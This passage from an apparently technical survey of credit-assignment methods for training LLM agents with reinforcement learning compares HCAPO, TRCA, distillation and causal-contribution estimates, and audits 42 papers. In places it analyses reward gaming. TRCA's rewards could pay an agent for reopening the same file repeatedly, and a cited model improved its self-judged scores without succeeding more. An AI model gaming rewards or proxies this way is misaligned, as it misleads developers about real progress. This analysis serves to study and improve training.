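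The method also depends on a short, known answer. A bug can have many correct fixes, and a reference patch may become less predictable as the agent works toward a different fix. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may not work for long outputs such as patches, and suggest signals based on running the code instead.

### Judging an action after the result is known

Some of the information about an action becomes available only when the attempt ends. Hindsight credit assignment compares how likely an action was under the policy with how likely it looks given that the attempt succeeded. For a pass-or-fail reward, Bayes' rule turns this ratio into a comparison of success chances:

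$$\rho = \frac{P(a \mid s, \text{pass})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{pass} \mid s)}$$

In the coding task, the exact ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for editing the right file and 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 for editing the wrong one. The wrong edit gets 0.5 even in an attempt that recovers and passes, so exact hindsight ratios could reveal a mistake that the final reward alone cannot.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the ratio with the agent's own model. Its method, HCAPO, puts the successful outcome into the prompt and scores each action the agent took by the probability the model then assigns to it. It divides each score by the average score in the attempt, limits the result to a fixed range and multiplies the return by it. The scoring takes one pass over the existing text, with no new generation, and accounts for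 about 8.3% of training time.

HCAPO's division is a weak point. The exact formula divides an action's probability given the outcome by the same action's probability without knowledge of the outcome. HCAPO instead divides by the average probability, given the outcome, of all the actions in the attempt. Suppose knowing that the attempt passed raises the probability of the right edit from 0.50 to 0.75 and leaves that of a routine file listing at 0.95. The exact ratios are 1.5 for the edit and 1 for the listing. If the attempt contains only these two actions, HCAPO's ratios are 0.88 and 1.12, so the listing gets more credit than the edit.

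Two further choices limit what HCAPO can detect. If failures score 0, multiplying the return by any ratio still gives 0, so the hindsight ratio cannot distinguish good turns from bad ones in a failed attempt. In successful attempts, HCAPO replaces negative hindsight advantages with zero, so a wrong edit in an attempt that still succeeds gets no hindsight bonus but keeps its positive weight from the group comparison.

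With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO completed 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 77.6% for GRPO and 90.8% for GiGPO. On WebShop, HCAPO succeeded on 73.8% of tasks, GRPO on 66.1% and GiGPO on 72.8%. HCAPO did much better than GRPO on both benchmarks but only about as well as GiGPO, which compares turns from matching states. On seven sets of search questions, Tan and colleagues report an average of 48.3% for HCAPO with the 7B model, but the seven scores they list average 47.3%, compared with 47.2% for GiGPO.

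WebShop attempts also fell to about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 for GRPO. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the removal of redundant actions. However, they define an action as redundant when its hindsight score is low, and training rewards high scores, so the fall in redundant actions is not independent evidence of this. HCAPO also discounts the return, which could shorten attempts by itself.

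Using the policy to judge itself is also risky. Ma and colleagues cite a study in which a model rewarded for its own predictions improved them without succeeding more often. HCAPO limits this problem by multiplying its scores by the real outcome, and TRACE avoids training its judge by keeping the reference model frozen.

### Criteria for each turn

A developer can also define what counts as a useful step. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write criteria for each type of task before training begins. These criteria include evidence items for useful information that a turn reveals, execution items for completed parts of the task, and invalidity items for commands that the environment cannot run. During training, TRCA checks each turn against these items using what the environment shows, without calling a judge model.

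Evidence about intermediate steps is useful early in training, when there are few successes to learn from. In a sample of attempts by a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 96.5% failed, and 85.6% of the groups of attempts had no success. Human annotators and a strong language model judged that 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts still gave useful information, such as a valid command or a completed subtask.

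TRCA mixes two rewards. One pays for every item a turn satisfies and subtracts for invalid commands. The other pays only when a turn satisfies a positive item that no earlier turn in the attempt has satisfied:

$$r_t = (1-\lambda)\,r_t^{\text{every time}} + \lambda\,r_t^{\text{first time only}}$$

This λ is a mixing weight, not the GAE parameter. At the default of 0.8, satisfying an item again earns a fifth of the original reward. Before TRCA normalizes the returns, an agent could therefore earn as much by reopening the same relevant file five times as by taking one new step. Setting λ to 1 would remove this incentive, but it lowered ALFWorld success from 92.0% to 88.3%. The repeated rewards seem to have been more useful than harmful there, perhaps because they also carry the penalty for invalid commands.

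With a 7-billion-parameter model, TRCA completed 94.5% of ALFWorld tasks and 83.8% of WebShop tasks, compared with 83.3% and 75.0% for GRPO. The closest competitor, GraphGPO, which spreads credit through a graph of visited states, scored 93.3% and 80.3%. TRCA also compares turns from similar states, so its lead over GRPO can't be credited to the criteria alone. Better evidence of their value is that removing either reward lowered performance on all three groups of tasks, and removing the reward for new items lowered it more.

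Fixed criteria suit these environments because household chores and purchases follow a few patterns. A list of criteria for software repair might reward opening the file named in an error message even when the fault lies in another file. Like the overseer's approval in MONA, the criteria can also fail to reward a good strategy that their author did not think of.

### Distillation from a teacher

A stronger model can give feedback on every token without waiting for the outcome. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the attempt and a teacher model computes how probable it finds each of the student's tokens. The weight on a token is

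$$w_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the weight is −1.6, and training makes the token less likely. This signal is much denser than one reward per attempt, but it measures agreement with the teacher, not the token's contribution to the result.

Distillation therefore changes the objective. The weights do not telescope, and their average total is highest when the student copies the teacher exactly. Suppose the teacher reads the failing test 70% of the time, and the coding task is otherwise unchanged after that choice. A student that matches the teacher passes 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 31% of the time. That is better than 25%, but a student that always read the test would pass 40% of the time.

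Adding the outcome reward moves the optimum without removing the teacher's influence. If β is the weight on the distillation term, the best probability of each choice is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\beta}$$

where Q(a) is the chance of passing after that choice. With β = 1, the student should read the test 76% of the time, and with β = 0.1 it should do so 98% of the time. A developer can use a strong teacher to learn quickly and then reduce β, so that the final policy depends mainly on the tests. The survey by Zhang makes a similar distinction. It lists OPID, which combines outcome advantages with distillation, as a neighboring technique because it does not directly estimate how much an action contributed to the outcome.

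### When a comparison identifies a causal contribution

None of these signals directly measures what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Zhang defines an action's contribution as the average difference in reward between that action and a stated alternative, starting from the same state and continuing under the same rules:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(a) - R(a') \,\big|\, \text{same state, same continuation rules}\big]$$

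A step's contribution depends on the alternative it is compared with. After the agent has read the test, editing the right file contributes 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 compared with editing the wrong file. Compared with the policy's average choice, it contributes 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is the advantage. Both numbers could change if a more capable agent finished the attempts.

Zhang proves that restoring the same state, including files and running processes, and then running both actions gives an unbiased estimate of this difference.

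A text log may not settle even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent keeps a private note, missing from the log, about whether a database server needs a restart. The note prompts a restart in half of the attempts, and every attempt passes. Two explanations fit this log equally well:

| | Attempts with a restart | Attempts without a restart | Average effect of restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
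| Restarting helps | Would have failed without it | Would have passed either way | +0.5 |
| Restarting hurts | Would have passed either way | Would have failed with it | −0.5 |

No analysis of the log can choose between them, because the missing note determined the action. A larger log would have the same problem.

Despite this result, ordinary policy gradient training still assigns credit correctly on average by comparing many attempts, without restoring the sandbox, as long as it uses the agent's full context. The agent samples each action from probabilities that depend only on that context, so hidden facts about the sandbox can influence the choice only through it. Credit can be wrong when logs omit part of what the agent saw, or when a judge reads only a shortened transcript.

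Zhang classifies scores from critics, judges and hindsight methods as predictions or proxies unless someone has checked them against real continuations. ProCredit's progress signal is a fact about the environment but still a proxy for the chance of passing, because an edit that fixes three tests may make the fourth harder to fix. A developer could test any of these signals by restoring the state at a sample of turns, running alternative actions and comparing the measured differences in outcome with the assigned credit.

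### An audit of 42 papers

Zhang also checked what 42 papers on credit assignment report about their experiments. Fifteen cover reasoning, 23 cover agents or a mixture of the two, and four cover multi-agent systems.

| What the paper reports | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| A comparison with credit for whole attempts | 40 |
| A test that isolates the credit method | 39 |
| Fully matched model, data and budget | 19 |
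| The method's extra cost, as a direct number | 21 |
| Variation between repeated training runs | 10 |
| No estimate of uncertainty at all | 21 |

Another 21 papers only partly matched the model, data and budget. Seven repeated the evaluation but not the training. Twelve papers described cost without giving numbers, and six didn't report it at all. The 42 papers are not a random sample, and a missing number does not mean that a method fails. But when budgets differ, a higher score may come from more attempts or tuning rather than better credit assignment.

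GRPO's reported score on WebShop varies between papers, as it does on ALFWorld. Tan and colleagues took their GRPO score of 66.1% from earlier work, while Zhang and colleagues report 75.0% with the same 7-billion-parameter model. HCAPO's score of 73.8% is 7.7 points above the first GRPO score but 1.2 points below the second.
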